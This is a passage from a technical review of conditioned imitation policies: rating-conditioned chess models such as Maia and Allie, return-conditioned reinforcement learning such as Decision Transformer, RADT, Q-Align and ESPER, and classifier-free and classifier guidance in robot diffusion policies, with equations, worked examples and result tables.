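The first property is strict, since one tiny dip disqualifies a position. The second excludes positions where the model chooses the same move at every rating, so the 78% of positions without it are not all failures. Changing the player's own rating altered up to 22% of Maia-2's moves, and changing the opponent's rating altered up to 6%.

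These results show that changing Maia-2's label shifts play in the right direction more consistently than switching between Maia networks does. They don't show whether the shift is large enough, which only games can test. Tang and colleagues had people play both models on Lichess, but measured how often the players asked for a rematch (41.2% for Maia-2 and 40.3% for Maia).

Categories also hide differences within them, and Maia-2's top category covers everyone above 2000. Allie instead learns only two vectors, a weak one for 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixes them for a rating $k$:

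$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

Allie, an autoregressive transformer, represents each player's rating as a mix of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play. A rating of 1500, for example, is 60% weak and 40% strong. The model receives one mixed vector for each player before the moves of the game. Nearby ratings get similar inputs, and because every game trains both vectors, ratings with few games benefit from games at other ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for Maia-3, with the two vectors at ratings of 0 and 5000.

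### Allie's games against people

Allie's developers ran four versions of it on Lichess, along with Maia. For Maia, they always used the network closest to the opponent's rating. The five systems played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people. Of the four Allie versions, the plain policy picks each move at random according to its predicted probabilities, and the top-move version always plays the most probable move. The other two add search.

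| System | Moves matched | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, plain policy | 55.7% | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move | not reported | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9% | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

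Allie's plain policy predicted human moves more accurately than Maia by 4.1 percentage points, and its mean error in playing strength was 19 Elo lower, but the two were equally weak against 2500-rated players. Adding adaptive search to the plain policy raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and lowered the error by 78 Elo. Allie's two search versions had the same accuracy, but their performance against 2500-rated players differed by 210 Elo.

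If the games were spread evenly, each system played about 190 games in each of the eight rating groups. Each performance estimate would then be uncertain by about 25 points, and by more where the results were one-sided. The 19-point difference between Maia and the plain policy could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from 127 to 49 is too large for chance to explain.

The plain policy responded to its label. Its mean error was far below the 400 points of a model with fixed strength. It played close to its opponents' level up to about 2100 but scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. Adding search fixed this, though it made Allie slightly too strong for beginners. Against 1100-rated players, the plain policy came closer to the right level than either search version.

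### Search that stays close to human play

Besides the next move, Allie predicts how long a person would think about it and who will win. It learned all three from human games. The search, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, uses these predictions as follows:

1. From the current position, it follows a line of moves that are likely for a person and have led to good positions so far.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined, the network estimates the result of the game from there, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
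3. It adds this estimate to the running averages of the moves that led there, and starts again.

Each repetition is called a *rollout*, which in game search means an imagined line of play rather than a game actually played. Fixed search uses 50 rollouts for every move. Adaptive search also averages 50, but makes the number proportional to the predicted human thinking time. A position predicted to take a person twice as long as usual gets about 100.

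With enough repetitions, the search approaches the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)-\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of each move and $p_\theta$ is the plain policy. The second term penalises departures from human play. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ p_\theta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the plain policy gives a 96% probability to a good move with value 0.2 and 4% to a blunder with value −0.6, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. The formula cuts the blunder's probability from 4% to 0.3%. If two sound moves differ in value by only 0.02, their relative odds change by just 7%. The search makes blunders much rarer but leaves most of the choice between reasonable moves to the human policy, which would explain why accuracy stays the same.

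Adaptive search keeps $\lambda$ constant across positions, so the extra repetitions in difficult positions improve the value estimates without weakening the pull towards human moves.

Search can reduce fidelity. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten repetitions of tree search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points. Allie's developers consider its penalty essential for keeping the search close to human play, but the two models also differ in their networks and value estimates, which may contribute to the different results.

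### A mistake in one position out of fifty

Consider a model that plays exactly like people of the requested rating, except that in 2% of positions it makes a serious mistake they would not make. Its accuracy can fall by at most two points. It may not fall at all, because a sampled mistake can come from a move with a low probability while the model's first choice is still correct. The imitation loss rises by $-\ln 0.98$, or 0.02 nats per move, where the smaller Maia-3 models have a total loss of about 1.4. But the chance of at least one such mistake in a game of 40 moves is

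$$1-0.98^{40}\approx 0.55$$

How much rating a model loses through serious mistakes depends on the opponent. If a serious mistake against strong players lowers the model's expected score from 50% to 15%, its average over all games is 31%, which corresponds to playing about 140 points too weakly. Weaker players often lose the advantage again. If the expected score drops only to 35%, the average is 42% and the loss is about 60 points. The same mistake rate therefore lowers the rating more at the top of the scale, where Allie's plain policy fell short.

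Imitating strong players also makes a network more likely to make mistakes that the players themselves would avoid. For example, two captures may look equally good although one loses to a reply several moves later. A 2500-rated player works this out and chooses correctly. A network that can't distinguish the captures minimises its training loss by giving each a probability of 50%, and then plays the losing one half the time. Search supplies the missing calculation. Monroe and colleagues similarly argue that weak players are hard to predict because they are inconsistent, and strong players because their moves are sophisticated.

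Players' comments on Allie fit this explanation. Many complained of blunders late in the game, yet Allie predicted human moves most accurately in the last part of games. A player rated 2038 wrote that the plain policy had given away a piece for no visible reason in both of their games. A direct test would compare how many serious mistakes per game the model makes with how many people at the same rating make.

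Adaptive search predicted moves better than the plain policy for players rated 2300 and above, but this improvement barely shows in accuracy averaged over all ratings. Accuracy in each rating band is therefore a better guide than the overall figure, though it still doesn't measure how much each wrong move worsens the position.

### Why playing the top move did not help

Always playing the most probable move should remove low-probability mistakes. The version that did this had the worst calibration in the trial, but it also differed from the plain policy in its rating label, which stayed at 2500 whoever the opponent was. Much of its excess strength against beginners therefore came from a label that was too high for them.

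The games against 2500-rated players are a fairer comparison, because both versions then had about the same label. Playing the top move raised performance from 2136 to 2260, still about 240 points short. This method cannot avoid a mistake when the mistake is the most probable move. At lower ratings, it causes the committee effect that Anderson and colleagues described, because it removes mistakes that real players at that level make.

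For a given rating label, a model's move-matching accuracy is the same whether it samples its moves or always plays the most probable one, because the metric depends only on the most probable move. The rating label alone does not determine an opponent's strength. The *Maia-3* documentation from CSSLab, which developed the model, lists rating and sampling temperature as separate settings, with a temperature of zero meaning that the model always plays its top move.

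### Maia-3 and the ends of the scale

Maia-3, which doesn't use search, matches 57.1% of human moves on Allie's test set, more than Allie does with search. Its lead over Allie without search grows with the players' rating and reaches about five percentage points for very strong players. Maia-3 may therefore have fixed some of the weakness that Allie needed search to correct. But Monroe and colleagues report no games that test whether Maia-3 plays at the requested rating, and Allie's results show that Maia-3's strength can't be inferred from its accuracy at predicting moves.

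Some evidence suggests that the label affects mistakes. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised Maia-3's label from 700 to 2500 in positions where a player can attack the king and queen at once. The probability of the most likely piece-losing move fell by more than half when the attacking piece was a pawn, knight or rook, and by a third when it was a bishop. Litman did not compare these changes with those in real players.

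Interpolation lets the user enter any rating, including ones with little training data. A request for 3000 gives Maia-3 a valid mixture, 40% weak and 60% strong. However, *Matilda* (2026), which describes a method for adding engine search to human-move models, calls Maia-3's rating input unreliable above 2600. Very low ratings cause a similar problem. *UniMaia* (2026) presents a chess policy that takes written prompts and builds on a strong engine's network. Its move probabilities change smoothly with the requested rating, but far below the ratings in its training data it partly returns to stronger play. Lichess has no ratings under 600, so the policy had no examples of play below that level to imitate.

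### What the label changes inside Maia-2

*Playing Dumb* tests whether a low rating label makes Maia-2's internal state less informative about the board or changes how the network uses that information. The test uses more than a million positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state. Their accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating label. In the same positions, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% for labels below 1200 to 89.4% for labels between 1800 and 1999. That range is much wider than in ordinary play because the researchers chose positions where the label changes the move.

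For each concept, they then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the internal state into move probabilities. With the lowest labels, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The information needed for a good move was therefore still present when the model played badly. The retrained layers did not make Maia-2 a better player in general, because a layer trained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions that depended on another concept.

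Tang and colleagues had earlier found that Stockfish's overall judgement of who stands better was harder to read from Maia-2's internal state when the model was given a low rating label. Simple facts, such as whether a player can capture the queen, were equally easy to read at every rating.

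## Does a policy asked for a given score deliver it?

A policy asked for a given score often fails to deliver it. Decision Transformer, the best-known policy of this kind, missed the requested score by an average of 19 points in tests on simulated running robots, where the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100. A policy that ignored the request and always scored 50 would have missed by 29. Changes to the network or its training have roughly halved the error. When the score depends partly on luck, however, even a policy that imitates its demonstrations perfectly can miss badly, and the remedy is to train with a different label.

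### Turning a score into a label

The *return* of an episode is its total reward. Return-conditioned learning labels each recorded action with the *return-to-go*, the reward that followed from that step to the end:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The recordings already contain the rewards, so these labels need no human annotation. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) turns each recording into one sequence with three tokens per step, in this order: the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$.

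A transformer learns to predict each action from the tokens before it, going back at most $K$ steps. For continuous actions the loss is the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\lVert a_t-\hat a_t\rVert^2$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the predicted action. For discrete actions it is the usual negative log-probability. Neither loss compares the score that the policy achieves with the score in its label.

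After training, the user sets the initial target score, and the program subtracts each reward received from it. If the target is zero at the end, the policy delivered exactly the score the user requested.

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted high scores, and the label helped when the recordings varied in quality. On data that mixed runs from an expert policy with runs from a half-trained one, Decision Transformer averaged 100.8 (100 is the expert's level) across three simulated robots, while cloning without the label averaged 58.7. When all the runs came from the half-trained policy, both averaged 61.4. These results show that the label can separate good runs from mediocre ones, but not whether a policy asked for a score of 30 will score 30.

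### A target with little influence

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tested this by requesting seven evenly spaced scores between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns in each data set. On one set of recordings of a four-legged robot, Decision Transformer's remaining target fell in nearly a straight line and ended far below zero, whatever score was requested, because the robot kept collecting reward at the same pace after reaching its target.

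Tanaka and colleagues blame the transformer's attention weights, which add up to one, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for others. In the first layer of the trained model, the state token used to predict the action put most of its attention weight on other states and very little on the returns, so little information about the target could reach the action.

Their remedy, RADT, separates the returns from the states and actions, and brings them back in two ways:

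- A second attention layer lets each state or action token draw only on return tokens. The weights still add up to one, but now none of them can go to states.
- A small network reads the return-to-go $\hat R_j$ at step $j$ and computes a scale $\gamma_j$ and a shift $\beta_j$ for the state and action tokens of the same step. For a state token this gives $(1+\gamma_j)\,\text{LayerNorm}(s_j)+\beta_j$, where LayerNorm puts the token's numbers on a standard scale.

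The table shows the average distance between requested and achieved scores, scaled so that the lowest request in each data set is 0 and the highest is 100. Decision ConvFormer is a variant of Decision Transformer that uses convolution instead of attention. The first three rows are averages over four robots, and the last is an average over four Atari games.

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer | RADT |
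|---|---|---|---|
| Training history of an improving policy | 12.7 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | 17.3 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
| Half-trained policy only | 28.5 | 26.3 | 20.0 |
| Atari games | 67.2 | 69.8 | 21.0 |

RADT cut the average error on the robots from 19.5 to 10.8. The Atari average depends heavily on one game, Qbert, where the error fell from 184 to 41. Without Qbert, the average error fell from 28 to 14.

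Always scoring 50 would give an error of 28.6, so Decision Transformer showed no useful control on the recordings of a single half-trained policy. RADT reduced the error only from 36.9 to 36.3 on HalfCheetah, one of the robots in those recordings. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the very uneven spread of returns in the data. If nearly all the runs earn about the same return, the label carries little information about the action, so by the mutual-information bound, using the label can barely reduce the imitation loss.

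Attention is probably only part of the problem, since Decision ConvFormer does not use it and was nearly as inaccurate as Decision Transformer. On the first type of recording, RADT's scale and shift alone cut Decision Transformer's error by about 60%, its extra attention layer alone by about 40%, and the two together by almost 70%. RADT also scored at least as high as Decision Transformer when the researchers requested high returns, so better control did not reduce peak performance. The researchers did not compare the two models' imitation losses.

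### Keeping the requests in order

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, swept the target over a wider range, from a random policy's score (0) to an expert's (100). They raised the target in steps of 100 reward points, ran each policy 30 times per target and calculated the root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. A policy that always scores 50 has an error of 28.9 on this measure.

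For HalfCheetah recordings from the half-trained policy, four of the five existing methods had errors between 28.1 and 29.2. The scores they achieved barely changed when the requested score changed.

Yang and Zhang's method, Q-Align, adds a constraint to the imitation loss. A second network, the critic $Q(s,a)$, estimates the future reward after an action. The constraint says that a higher target $R$ must never lead to an action of lower estimated value:

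$$\frac{\partial Q(s,\pi(s,R))}{\partial R}\ge 0$$

In training, the program shifts all the targets in a sequence by a random amount $\delta$ and predicts the actions again. If a higher target has produced a less valuable action, or a lower target a more valuable one, the loss adds the difference in value:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}^{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\text{wrong order}\}\,\big|Q(s_i,\hat a_i^{\,\delta})-Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\big|$$

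Pairs already in the right order add nothing. The critic keeps learning during this stage, using the actions the policy chooses when its target is higher than the recorded return.

A policy can satisfy the constraint without responding to its target, because if its actions don't change with the target, they are never in the wrong order. However, a real network's predictions always vary slightly with the target, and each correction raises the value of an action at a high target or lowers it at a low one. These corrections probably widen the gap between high and low requests, while the imitation loss ties each target to recorded behaviour.

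The next table shows averages over nine data sets from three robots. QT and QCS are variants of Decision Transformer that push the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, regardless of the target score. RADT's peak score includes three results from Tanaka and colleagues.

| Method | Control error | Score when the target is high |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 17.9 | 82.2 |
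| RADT | 18.6 | 82.0 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| Q-Align | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT and QCS reach high scores, but they match the requested score less closely than a policy that always scores 50. Q-Align has the best control and the highest peak score. Most of the gain in control comes from the ordering penalty, which cut Decision Transformer's error from 21.4 to 12.8 without changing the network. Adding a convolution layer reduced the error further, to about 9.

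Some of the remaining error comes from requests for scores higher than the policy can reach. On HalfCheetah recordings from the half-trained policy, Q-Align's best score is 65.3. If it met every request up to 65.3 and scored 65.3 on every higher request, its error would be 11.8. The measured error is 12.4, so it must closely follow the requests it can meet.

The wider range of requests explains only part of the difference between RADT's two reported errors. On HalfCheetah's training-history recordings, Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 1.8, while Yang and Zhang measured 50.2. Given RADT's best score of 41.3 on those data, the wider range can account for an error of about 26. The remaining error suggests that unfamiliar targets made RADT's behaviour collapse, or that the two groups' training runs differed.

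Q-Align depends on its critic. When Yang and Zhang froze the critic after its initial training, the average error rose to 23.1, slightly worse than plain Decision Transformer. Most of the added error came at low targets, where the robots fell over in the first few steps and scored close to zero. Hitting a target of 20 takes skill because the robot has to run slowly without falling. In mazes that reward only reaching the goal, the critic's estimates correlated weakly with actual returns (0.26 to 0.36, compared with 0.94 for one of the robots).

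In another test, HalfCheetah had to run at a given speed between 0 and 3, although the models had learned only from ordinary returns. For each model, the researchers tried 40 return targets for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, then interpolated between the best ones. Q-Align's average penalty was 142 over 200 steps, or 0.7 per step, compared with 3.8 per step for Decision Transformer. Q-Align's speed was most likely off by somewhat less than 0.7.

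Yang and Zhang argue that the ordering penalty need not conflict with imitation, since some policy can fit every recorded action and still rank the targets correctly. This resembles the common-optimum argument, but they report no imitation losses to test it. At high targets, Q-Align clearly departs from the demonstrations, scoring 65.3 on HalfCheetah where plain cloning of the same recordings scores 43.1. Nobody has checked whether Q-Align reaches lower scores, which the demonstrators did achieve, in the same way they did.

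### Why luck breaks control

Suppose that a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Demonstrators choose each half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a formula for the policy that imitates such data perfectly:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the demonstrators' policy and $g$ is the requested return. The fraction is how often an action leads to $g$ divided by how often $g$ occurs overall. The safe action never yields a return of 10, so when $g=10$ its probability is zero and the policy always chooses the gamble.

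| Request | Action | Requests met | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gamble | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | Safe | 100% | 5 |
| 0 | Gamble | 90% | 1 |
| None | Half and half | – | 3 |

A user who requests the highest score therefore gets an average of 1, less than a policy without labels would give. The policy imitates the demonstrators without error, since everyone who scored 10 had gambled. But the demonstrations labelled "10" exclude the nine losing gambles for every winning one, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that.

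Part of this failure is unavoidable, because no policy can reach a score of 10 in more than one attempt in ten. The rest comes from conditioning on a lucky result, and in some cases no choice of target avoids it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two actions where the only possible returns are 0 and 1. Suppose the good action wins 99% of the time, but demonstrators choose it only 1% of the time. The bad action wins 1% of the time, and they choose it 99% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a policy asked to win chooses each one half the time. It wins 50% of its attempts, while always choosing the good action would win 99%.

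### Labels without luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove exactly which requests a perfect imitator with memory can reliably meet. Let $I(\tau)$ be the label of a recording and $z$ the request. The policy always delivers $z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},I(\tau)=z)$$

Once the starting state and the actions are known, the label must give no further information about what the environment will do. "Scored 5" passes this test, but "scored 10" fails because the gamble wins 10% of the time overall and 100% of the time in recordings with that label.

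Their method, ESPER, builds labels that pass:

1. One network sorts the recordings into groups, and a second tries to predict each next state from the history and the group. The first network learns groups that help to predict the actions but don't help the second network.
2. ESPER computes the average return of each group.
3. A policy trains on the recordings with this average as its label.

In the gamble, each action would form one group, and the groups would be labeled 5 and 1. A policy asked for 5 gets 5, and a policy asked for 1 gets 1 on average. No recording is labeled 10. The user now controls the expected score but not the score in a single episode.

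Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. Decision Transformer won at most 57% of its games and did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. ESPER won up to 81%, and the researchers could set its win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80% by changing the target. ESPER also won or lost nearly every game of Connect Four as requested, against an opponent that sometimes failed to use one of the columns. ESPER's weak point is its first step, because adversarial training can be unstable and the second network has to predict the environment well.

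### Later replies

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the recorded returns and trains a critic to estimate the mean and spread of the return after each action. The policy's loss includes a penalty when the estimated mean differs from the requested return. The penalty's weighting favours actions that exceed the request, so the method suits users who want a high score better than those who want an exact one.

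In games, a high return may only reflect a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer therefore labels an action with the return it would bring against the strongest replies. These labels are accurate only if the opponent is the sole source of uncertainty. In games with dice or shuffled cards, they can also reflect luck.

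In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address the policy's inability to combine good parts of different recordings. At every step, they give the policy the highest return-to-go that any recording achieved from the current state, instead of lowering the target by each reward received. They prove that this policy does at least as well as one that follows the usual rule, but the user can no longer choose a score. The method also doesn't correct for luck. The highest recorded return in the gamble is 10, so this policy would gamble too.

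Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favourable result for requests that an episode either meets or fails. A policy that perfectly imitates the successful recordings never succeeds less often than the demonstrators did. In the example with the rarely chosen good action, the success rate rises from 2% to 50%. For a single decision, the relative gain is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(a)]}{\big(\mathbb{E}_a[Q(a)]\big)^2}$$

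where $Q(a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$ and the demonstrators' choices determine the average. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the gain is tiny, and the success rate goes from 50% to 50.005%.

Russo's guarantee holds even for the gamble. If success means scoring 10, the formula gives a relative gain of 1, and the success rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The average return still falls from 3 to 1, because scoring 10 was a poor stand-in for scoring well. Russo warns that this can happen whenever a user defines success by a return threshold. If the threshold is lowered so that success means scoring at least 5, the policy takes the safe action 91% of the time and averages 4.6.

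## What does it cost to push a trained policy harder towards the label?

Pushing a trained policy harder towards the label makes it choose actions that are rare in the demonstrations. A moderate push often improves control, but too strong a push makes movements erratic and lowers task success. The usual method is *guidance*, which strengthens the label's influence on a diffusion or flow policy after training. Robotics researchers who use guidance mostly report success rates, so the drop in fidelity is less well known than the drop in success.

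### Two forms of guidance

A diffusion policy removes noise from an action in small steps. At each step, its network estimates the direction in which the noisy action $a$ becomes more probable, which is the gradient $\nabla_a\log p(a\mid s)$. Bayes' rule shows what a label adds:

$$\nabla_a\log p(a\mid s,y)=\nabla_a\log p(a\mid s)+\nabla_a\log p(y\mid s,a)$$

The first term points towards actions that demonstrators took in this state, and the second towards actions that produce the label. Guidance multiplies the second term by a strength $w$.

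*Classifier guidance* takes the second term from a separate network:

1. The policy, which needs no label input, estimates the noise in the current action.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that this action will produce the label $y$.
3. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the change in the action that would raise this probability fastest.
4. The program adds $w$ times this change to the policy's own correction, takes one small step and starts again.

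*Classifier-free guidance* uses only the policy's network. During training, the program hides the label in a random share of the examples, so the network learns to predict both with and without it. During a rollout, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program combines them:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(a,s)+w\,\big[\epsilon(a,s,y)-\epsilon(a,s)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the estimated noise, and the difference in brackets replaces the classifier's gradient. At $w=0$ the policy ignores the label, at $w=1$ it is the ordinary conditional policy, and above 1 its prediction moves further in the direction the label changed it. For flow policies, the same formula combines two velocities instead of two noise estimates.

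Both forms aim at the distribution

$$p_w(a\mid s,y)\ \propto\ p(a\mid s)\,p(y\mid s,a)^w$$

BCPMI, the weighted form of cloning that exaggerates what is distinctive about a style, has the same optimum as guidance with $w=2$.

### Why the samples differ from the target

Even with perfect networks, guidance doesn't sample exactly from $p_w$ unless $w$ is 0 or 1. Many clean actions could lie behind one noisy action $a^k$, and the probability of the label given $a^k$ is an average over them. Guidance raises this average to the power $w$, but sampling from $p_w$ requires the average of the powers:

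$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid s,a)\mid a^k\big]\Big)^w\ \neq\ \mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid s,a)^w\mid a^k\big]$$

Suppose one noisy action is equally likely to become an action that yields the label 10% of the time or one that yields it 90% of the time. Another noisy action can only become one that yields it 50% of the time. The average is 0.5 for both, so guidance with $w=3$ gives both a factor of 0.125. The target gives the first a factor of 0.365, almost three times as much, because that noisy action can still become the 90% action.

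Real networks add a second error. In *DynaGuide*, their paper on a method for steering robots, Du and Song (2025) explain that a strong push can produce noisy actions unlike any in training. The policy then estimates the noise incorrectly, and the errors grow over the remaining steps.

### One decision with an uncertain outcome

In this example, the policy chooses once among three actions, and whether the label comes true then depends on chance. The demonstrators chose the actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the actions yield the label with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The table below shows how the policy behaves under the target distribution $p_w$, and its last column gives the extra imitation loss, in nats, on demonstrations that have the label.

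| Strength $w$ | Common action | Middle action | Rare action | Success | Extra imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 28% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 48% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 65% | 30% | 60% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1% | 54% | 45% | 68% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 27% | 73% | 79% | 1.84 |

At $w=1$ the policy exactly imitates the demonstrations with the requested label, and it succeeds 48% of the time. Guidance with $w=3$ raises success to 68%, but in 45% of its decisions the policy then takes an action that makes up only 5% of the data. Fidelity and control conflict here because the same action can lead to different outcomes. The highest possible success rate is 90%, and only a policy that always takes the rare action reaches it.

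If every action either always or never produced the label, each $p(y\mid s,a)$ would be 1 or 0. Raising these values to a power would not change them, so a perfect imitator would gain nothing from $w>1$. Even then, guidance can help a trained policy that has not fully learnt how its actions should depend on the label.

The model's estimate is also least reliable for the rare action. Suppose it gives that action a 0.9 chance of success when the true chance is 0.1. The success rate would then be 35% at $w=1$, 36% at $w=2$, 32% at $w=3$ and 21% at $w=5$. More guidance helps at first by replacing the common action with the middle one, then hurts as the mistaken estimate leads the policy to choose the rare action more often.

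Repeated decisions move the policy further from the data. If it faces the same choice twice in a row at $w=3$, it takes the rare action both times in 20% of rollouts, while the demonstrators do so only 0.25% of the time. The data would therefore contain few, if any, examples of what to do next.

### Pushing robots to follow instructions

Fang and colleagues applied guidance to the robot policies that often carried out a familiar task when the instruction named a new one. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), combines finished actions instead of noise estimates:

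$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{image}}+w\,(a_{\text{instructed}}-a_{\text{image}})$$

One branch receives only the image, while the other also receives the instruction. Because the formula needs only two actions, it also works for policies that don't use diffusion. Fang and colleagues call it a heuristic, since adding and subtracting actions does not in general produce samples from $p_w$.

Suppose the familiar object is 10 cm to the left and the named object is 10 cm to the right. The image-only branch aims at the familiar object, and the instructed branch, still partly influenced by the image, aims 2 cm to the right. With $w=1.5$, the combined aim is 8 cm to the right, close to the named object. But if the instructed branch had already aimed correctly at 10 cm to the right, the same guidance would move the aim to 20 cm, overshooting the object by 10 cm.

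The image-only branch can be either the original policy run without an instruction or a second policy that Fang and colleagues trained without instructions. They used $w=1.5$ for π0.5 and π0, and $w=3$ for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the image.

| Policy | Image-only branch | Touched named object | Completed new task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
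| π0.5 | Same policy | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Second policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0 | No guidance | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | Same policy | 31.9% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| π0 | Second policy | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Same policy | 5.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Second policy | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

Guidance improved control for all three policies, measured by how often the gripper touched the named object, but it improved task success less. With the second policy as the image-only branch, π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 points less often but the new one only 8.5 points more often, so the sum of the two rates fell from 74% to 58%. In many rollouts, therefore, the policy stopped following the old habit but did not complete the new task. Either the policy lacked the skill, which guidance cannot supply,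 or guidance made its movements less accurate.

Tests on a real arm were more favourable. In the experiment that added a few demonstrations of alternative tasks, guidance raised the number of successes in 40 trials from 3 to 8 with no added demonstrations, from 8 to 20 with one per task, and from 22 to 30 with two. The added demonstrations also helped, with or without guidance. In four other comparisons, on familiar tasks with 20 demonstrations each, successes went from 34 to 36 of 40, so this amount of guidance did not visibly harm performance on familiar tasks.

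Fang and colleagues tried the standard recipe for classifier-free guidance, hiding the instruction at random during training and using the resulting policy for both branches. In one group of tests, the guided policy completed 3.7% of new tasks, compared with 24.4% for the original policy without guidance, and it completed the old task in 86.5% of trials. They conclude that hiding instructions weakened the policy's response to language. This is plausible where the image nearly always reveals the task, because hiding the instruction further trains the network to act from the image alone.

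Guidance also takes time and memory. π0.5 took 80 milliseconds to produce a sequence of 15 actions without guidance and about 130 with it. Adding a second policy raised the memory needed from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes.

### What happens as the strength increases

Fang and colleagues varied the guidance strength for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. More guidance steadily reduced the policies' reliance on the image, but too much made manipulation less accurate. They chose the strengths above because those gave the best manipulation performance. If they made that choice on the same tasks they used to measure the gains, the reported gains may be slightly too high.

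*Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a flow policy conditioned on a prediction of what the cameras will see next, rather than on a behaviour label. A second model makes this prediction from the action the policy is still generating, and the two models correct each other as they remove noise. The paper varies the strength of the predicted observation on a simulated task in which an arm moves a cube to a target position.

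| Guidance strength | Success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96% |
| 1.25 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 91% |
| 1.75 | 88% |
| 2.0 | 92% |
| 2.5 | 86% |

Lee and colleagues describe the policy as robust over this range. If each figure comes from 100 rollouts, as in their other simulations, it is uncertain by two to four points. The ups and downs in the middle therefore mean little, but the fall from 96% to 86% is probably real. No guidance strength above 1 improved success. Removing the predictions lowered average success on this task from 89% to 74%, so the policy already used its condition well and guidance had little left to correct. The sweep does not test control, because nobody asked the robot for different behaviours.

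Tommoro Robotics uses classifier-free guidance on written instructions in its robot policy for repetitive industrial work. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Habilis-β* that strong guidance makes the robot follow instructions more actively and often move faster, but that its movements become too aggressive when $w$ is far above 1. The best strength varied between tasks, and on some the robot did best without guidance, so they treat $w$ as a setting to tune for each task. They give no success rates at different strengths, so the size of these effects is unknown.

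### Steering by the predicted outcome

Classifier guidance lets users add a request that the policy never received in training. An earlier method, inference-time policy steering (ITPS), pulls the robot's gripper towards a point in space that a person has chosen. This works for a switch in a fixed place but not for an object that moves between trials. In DynaGuide, the user supplies pictures of desired outcomes $g_i^+$ and, optionally, of undesired outcomes $g_j^-$. A dynamics model $h$ predicts the outcome of a noisy action, and the method scores the prediction by its distance from the pictures:

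$$d=\log\sum_i\exp\frac{-\lVert\phi(g_i^+)-h(s,a)\rVert^2}{\sigma}-\log\sum_j\exp\frac{-\lVert\phi(g_j^-)-h(s,a)\rVert^2}{\sigma}$$

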